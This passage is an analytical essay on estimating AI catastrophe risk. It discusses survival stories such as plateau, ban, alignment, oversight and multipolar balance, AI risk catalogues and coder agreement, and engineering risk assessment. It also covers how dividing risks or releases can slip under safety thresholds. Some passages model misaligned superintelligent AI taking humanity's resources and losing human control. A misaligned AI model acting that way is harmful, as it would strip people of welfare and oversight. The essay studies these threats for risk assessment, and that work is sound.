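She also objects that the four stories fit sudden disasters better than accumulative ones, in which AI gradually weakens society until some shock brings it down. Widespread use of connected but fairly modest AI systems could cause this, so a technical plateau wouldn't end the danger. Gradual weakening also makes a ban prompted by an accident less likely. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks kept less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures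 to alarm regulators. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well society could withstand a shock, as central banks now do with banks.

The effect on the estimate could be large. If AI progress stalls in half of all futures, but existing AI slowly causes a collapse in a tenth of those, the moderate optimist's risk rises by 5 percentage points to 11.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow harm because it covers such a long period. If fairly weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there was no technical plateau. This fits their definition but makes the first layer much harder to judge. If progress stopped tomorrow, nobody could say for centuries whether a technical plateau had occurred. An assessor would have to predict both whether scientists will build stronger AI and how society will cope with the AI that already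 exists.

They accept that their definition leaves out low welfare, but they doubt that it is likely. They suggest that if AI controlled humans, lasting misery would seem to require the AI to intend it. If competition for resources drove people down to subsistence, it would probably push them below that level, and they would go extinct.

That reply seems too quick. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a superintelligent AI that wants resources, doesn't share human goals and is stronger than humanity. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to limit what it steals. Humanity avoids catastrophe, but its welfare falls as its position weakens. In this model, the AI doesn't intend misery, and it doesn't drive humanity extinct because it gains more by not taking everything.

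Bargaining could have a similar result. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses the theory that what each side gets from a deal depends on what it would have without one. Suppose AI and humans divide 100 units of resources and share the gains from agreement equally. If AI could secure 40 units without a deal and humans 20, AI would get 60 and humans 40. If AI could secure 90 and humans nothing, AI would get 95 and humans 5. Whether humanity would count as surviving with 5 units depends on how survival is defined.

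### What the authors' replies concede

Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add multipolar survival as a fifth story. They compare it to research on using trusted AI systems to check more capable ones. The comparison fits worlds where some AI systems are aligned, but not Dung's harder case, where none are aligned and they only keep one another in check.

They are unsure whether having many powerful AI systems would be safer than having one. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. With one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. With many, about 30% would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, humanity might be guaranteed roughly 30% of the resources. But the AI systems might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and making an AI safe might leave it weaker than its rivals.

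They also agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Other things could keep the friend away, but if you have estimated these three correctly, you probably won't be far off.

However, people know a great deal about why friends miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligent AI. In the experiment on why a car might not start, even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from the list. Feeling that a list includes all the main survival stories is therefore weak evidence that it does.

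Conceding that these figures are only upper bounds matters most for the claim that the risk is at least 5%. The moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25% is compatible with a risk of 0.1%. If a fifth story had more than a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, the moderate optimist's risk would drop below 5%. The alignment fan's 21.6% would drop below 5% only if that chance were more than about 77%. The claim therefore depends on low estimates for the listed stories and on the missing ones not being very promising.

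Cappelen and colleagues defend the four categories as "conceptual engineering", the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose. They call the division "explanatorily useful and action-guiding", don't claim it is the only correct one, and expect others to refine it. This is a good answer to the complaint that some futures fit the categories awkwardly, but it doesn't justify any particular probability estimate. A useful set of categories can still lead people to give each one too much or too little probability.

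The division is fairly useful for deciding what to do. If a technical plateau is likely, researchers can concentrate on less dramatic harms. A ban requires political preparation, and oversight requires tools for detecting and shutting down dangerous systems. In the alignment story, people have a reason to treat AI systems well, because an AI that doesn't share human goals may still be willing to live alongside humans who cooperate with it.

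By this standard, the multipolar story should be its own category. Someone who relied on it would want to stop any single AI from becoming dominant, and better tools for human inspectors would do little to help.

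## Risk catalogues, safety thresholds and engineering practice

The four survival stories came from three philosophers who could talk through every awkward case together. Companies, regulators and the people who maintain incident databases need categories that many people can apply to thousands of cases without consulting one another.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, which is probably the largest collection of AI risk categories. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied out the risks in each, staying close to the original wording. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

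The team classifies the risks by cause and by type of harm. The causal questions are whether a human or an AI brings about the harm, whether it is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also allows the answer "other", so the 27 combinations of answers form a partition. The types of harm are grouped into seven domains and 24 subdomains, the same 24 kinds of risk that Saeri and colleagues' panel judged. These categories overlap, because many risks fit more than one. For example, AI-generated disinformation belongs under both "misinformation" and "malicious actors", but the coders had to choose whichever seemed more relevant.

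The source documents overlap only partly. Each covers 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% discuss risks from AI systems interacting with one another. They also use the same words differently. "Privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

One reviewer classified each risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. Other researchers have since provided some evidence on this question.

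### Sorting the same cases twice

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used a language model to sort risks from the Repository into its seven domains. The model chose the same domain as the human coder 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were not clear mistakes. For example, one entry describes an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model classified this as misuse, while the Repository lists it under failures of AI systems.

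The 24 subdomains leave more room for disagreement. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, had people label passages from company documents with whichever of the 24 risks they found there. It measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one analyst chooses "fraud" and "cyberattacks" and another chooses only "fraud", the similarity is 1/2. Average similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across pairs of people.

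*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that record why an incident happened from those that record what harm it did. The harm is probably easier to identify. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. They agreed acceptably well about the type of harm but only moderately about how the system had failed, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. This is a problem for anyone who divides AI risk by cause, such as misuse or misalignment.

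Rare categories can make agreement look better than it is. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people classified 300 records of how organisations and authorities responded to AI incidents. One put 3 records under "conflict of interest protections" and the other put 8, with only 1 in common. They still agreed on about 97% of the records for this category, because nearly all obviously belonged elsewhere. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.17. For court and law enforcement interventions it was 0.91, presumably because a lawsuit is easy to recognise.

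La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, divided the risks of AI agents at work into 15 categories, including "erroneous actions" and "capability erosion" (workers losing their skills). They tested whether the categories were distinct by comparing their definitions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in vocabulary between two categories was 0.01. Phrases can mean the same thing without sharing a word, as "skill erosion" and "deskilling" do, so the researchers also used a language model to compare meanings. By that measure, the average similarity was 0.24.

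An average is a weak check here. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs, so the average would be only about 0.01 even if two categories were identical and the other pairs had nothing in common. La Malfa and colleagues checked individual pairs of their 44 subcategories, and 99.9% fell below their limit for shared words. But two definitions can differ clearly and still describe harms that nobody can tell apart in practice.

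They also asked 26 workers to each classify five scenarios using three taxonomies. When the workers used the Repository's domains, 52% of their answers were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A category that covers half of the cases gives little information about any of them. The choice of scenarios partly explains this result, since they all concerned AI agents at work, while the Repository's domains also have to cover deepfakes and the electricity use of data centres. The workers found the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than one for generative AI, rating it 5.75 out of 7 compared with 5.46. A better test of whether the categories are distinct would be to give many workers the same scenario and count how often they chose the same category.

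### Harms, mechanisms and causes

The entries in some risk lists overlap because they are different kinds of things. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* gives the example of catalogues that put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Suppose a team of young engineers doesn't notice that its training data includes hardly any older job applicants, and its hiring software then rejects older people unfairly. Such a catalogue would list three risks, but there is only one harm, the unfair rejections. The biased data is the mechanism that produced it, and the team's lack of diversity is a cause further back.

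The auditing firm Eticas lists only harms as risks and records the mechanisms that can cause each harm under it. For instance, an AI model can leak personal data by revealing what someone typed into it or by repeating what it memorised in training. Auditors test the two mechanisms separately. Memorised data gets the worst severity score once the model reveals it in 30% of trials, but the cutoff is 60% for data that a user typed in, because that user at least knew that the model had it.

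### Why a longer list isn't a larger risk

The MIT AI Risk Repository had just over 700 risks when it was launched, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine documents and about 200 risk categories. The count rose because people published more lists of risks and the team read them, so the increase isn't evidence that AI became more dangerous, though it may have.

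Copying also inflates risk counts. Rao and colleagues collected the risks that developers describe when they share models on the website Hugging Face. They found 37,401 mentions, but only 2,863 distinct risks after removing duplicates.

Percentages of a list depend on how finely its entries are divided. The AI Risk Repository attributes 42% of its classified risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, but splitting one entry into five would change these figures. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such figures to design interventions, with training requirements for the human share and technical standards for the AI share. They acknowledge that the Repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact.

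La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios show how far a count can be from severity. They had a language model write up to five scenarios for each of 2,078 job tasks, 8,356 in all, and rate how severe each would be:

| Category | Scenarios | Share rated critical | Critical scenarios (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 3% | 77 |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 0% | almost none |
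| Operational failures | 744 | 21% | 156 |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 50% | 41 |
| Harm to the functioning of society | 34 | 68% | 23 |

Capability erosion has 52 times as many scenarios as harm to the functioning of society, but almost none of them are critical. The last column doesn't measure risk either, because it ignores how likely each scenario is. It also depends on the questions, since a model asked about one job task at a time will produce few scenarios about society as a whole.

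Counting real incidents avoids some of these problems. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares how security experts rank the risks of language models with how often those risks appear in incident records. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) first, but it ranked twelfth by incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second by incidents. Overall agreement between the rankings was so weak (a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57) that it could have been due to chance.

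The experts may still be right. Incident records contain only what someone noticed and reported, so they may miss successful prompt injections and can never include human extinction.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Engineers deal with this by attaching a probability and a consequence to every entry. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear power plants, proposed that a statement of risk should answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What would the consequences be? They defined risk as the whole set of answers:

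R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Here each s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is its consequence. For the electricity company's week-long blackout, with invented costs that depend on the cause, the set might be:

| Scenario | Probability within five years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without a blunder | 2.5% | £300 million |
| Blunder without an attack | 1.5% | £100 million |
| Both | 0.5% | £500 million |
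| Any other AI cause | 1% | £200 million |

The average loss is £13.5 million, but the set also gives a 3% chance of losing at least £300 million, which matters greatly to a company that such a loss would bankrupt. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance.

The scenarios should not overlap, since otherwise the probabilities count some futures twice, and the list should be complete. If the company forgot that an attack and a blunder could happen together, its total would be only half a percentage point too low, but it would wrongly conclude that it could never lose more than £300 million. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that nobody can list everything and suggested adding a catch-all scenario for whatever the list leaves out.

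### Adapting nuclear methods to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of building such a set and calculating its probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. That study was the first to use two kinds of diagram on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

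A fault tree works backwards from the failure, using "and" gates to join steps and "or" gates to join pathways. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forwards through the safeguards. If the electricity company puts the chance of an AI-assisted break-in at 7.5%, the chance that its alarms then miss the attacker at 50%, and the chance that its engineers then fail to restore power within a week at 80%, that branch has a probability of 3%.

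Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Modern AI systems are harder to diagram because they don't divide neatly into parts and can fail in new ways that the diagram doesn't include. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

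The adapted method starts with a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors go through these one by one instead of starting from well-known disaster scenarios, which should make them less likely to overlook unfamiliar ones. They then trace pathways from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system. Finally, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example to the nearest factor of ten, and write down their assumptions.

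When there is so little evidence, a figure like 2.7% implies too much precision and a band is better, but assessors need to take care when combining bands. Suppose ten pathways that can't happen together each fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%. Their total is between 1% and 10%, which is one band higher. Rating the system by the highest band of any single pathway would therefore understate the risk by a factor of ten.

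### What the workshop found about combining scenarios

Jackson and colleagues' paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, focuses on cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI. Current models of these risks usually cover a few representative scenarios, with estimates of how often each would start, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

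The paper suggests that many of these totals are lower bounds because so many scenarios are missing. A lower bound can still help someone choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. If the limit is 1% and the modelled scenarios add up to 0.8%, the true risk could easily be 2%.

Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, which the paper considers rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Multiplying the average chance of success at each step therefore underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as in the earlier example of the candidate whose support might be solid or shallow.

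Estimating every connection between inputs isn't practical either, because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Several participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building while the data are so poor.

The workshop came close to agreeing that the field needs several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, that is some reason to trust them. If the answers differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter. Two models may also give different estimates of the expected damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Using several models is sensible, but similar answers are only reassuring if the models don't share the same gaps, because models that all leave out the same scenario will give similar estimates that are all too low.

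### Slicing a risk under a limit

Suppose a regulator forbids any AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any one category. A developer assesses its system as a whole, gets 3%, and fails. The developer then divides the same risk into four categories that don't overlap, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each has a probability of 0.75%, so the system passes even though it is no safer than before.

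The developer may have chosen the four categories for an innocent reason, such as having different teams work on them. But it fares better under the rule than a competitor whose only risk is a 1.2% chance of a cyberattack, even though the competitor's system is less than half as dangerous.

A limit on the total solves this, because dividing a risk correctly never changes the total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar. It uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, and analysts compare this with the sum over all the accident sequences they have modelled, so splitting a sequence in two makes no difference. Under the commission's guidance, the assessment of a proposed change to a plant depends on the plant's total risk as well as the increase, and owners are supposed to track the cumulative effect of earlier changes. Otherwise, fifty changes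 that each added 0.9 in a million could together use up 45% of the benchmark.

Even this benchmark divides the risk, because it applies to each reactor separately. A site with six reactors could meet the benchmark at every reactor and still have a 6 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to decide whether each systemic risk they have identified is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is. But it gives no formula for deriving the overall judgement from the individual ones. It calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define these and that experts don't agree on what they are.

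Developers' safety frameworks mostly set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability, and crossing one triggers stronger security or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues describe these thresholds as largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. Meaningful uplift in biology can't be added to a moderate ability to hack to give a total risk. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did give each model an overall rating, but this was the model's highest rating in any category. A model rated medium in all four categories therefore got the same overall rating as a model with one medium rating and three low ones.

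Eticas also starts from the worst result when it grades a system. In its example, an old version of GPT-4 revealed personal data in 0%, 51% or 84% of trials, depending on how hard the tester pushed. The system gets the lowest grade because of the 84%. Adding easy tests would improve an average, but it wouldn't improve this grade. Since you can't tell from the worst result alone how widespread a problem is, Eticas also flags a risk when it appears in several tests, and adjusts a category's grade according to how many of its risks are of concern.

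Laws can also divide risk by incident. California's SB 53 counts a risk from advanced AI as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hundred separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not meet this threshold, although they would kill 4,000 people in total.

Separate thresholds are still useful. A team can use them to decide which safeguard to build, and testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is much easier than estimating its total risk. A regulator could keep them and add a limit on the total, even a rough one. It could also check whether a system would still pass if two neighbouring categories were merged. If the system would then fail, it passed because of how the list divided the risks.

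### One act or a series of acts

A risk can also be divided over time. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Johanna Thoma's article *Time for Caution* to argue that the principle doesn't settle whether to ban risky AI, because it doesn't specify whether it should be applied to one decision or to a whole series.

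Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a company plans to release 30 AI models over ten years, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The principle permits each release considered separately, and the benefits may even make each one seem required. But the 30 releases together have about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the principle forbids the plan as a whole.

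Waiting until the total gets close to the limit doesn't help much, because real limits are vague and one more release never seems to exceed them. A government also can't look for a policy that is right on both ways of counting, since they give opposite answers. Vredenburgh suspects that culture and politics will decide which method people use and, given how politicians have handled climate change, doubts that they will choose the longer view.

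Adding up the risk from four categories is easier than adding up the risk from 30 releases, because the categories all exist at once and one company can assess them. The later releases haven't happened yet, and the person who approves today's may have no say over them. A partial answer, modelled on the nuclear practice of tracking cumulative changes, is to give a company a fixed amount of risk for the decade and subtract each release's risk from it. If that amount were 1%, the company could release about ten such models instead of 30.

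That works only if somebody sets a single risk budget for all companies. If each of five companies used all of its own 1% budget, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9%.
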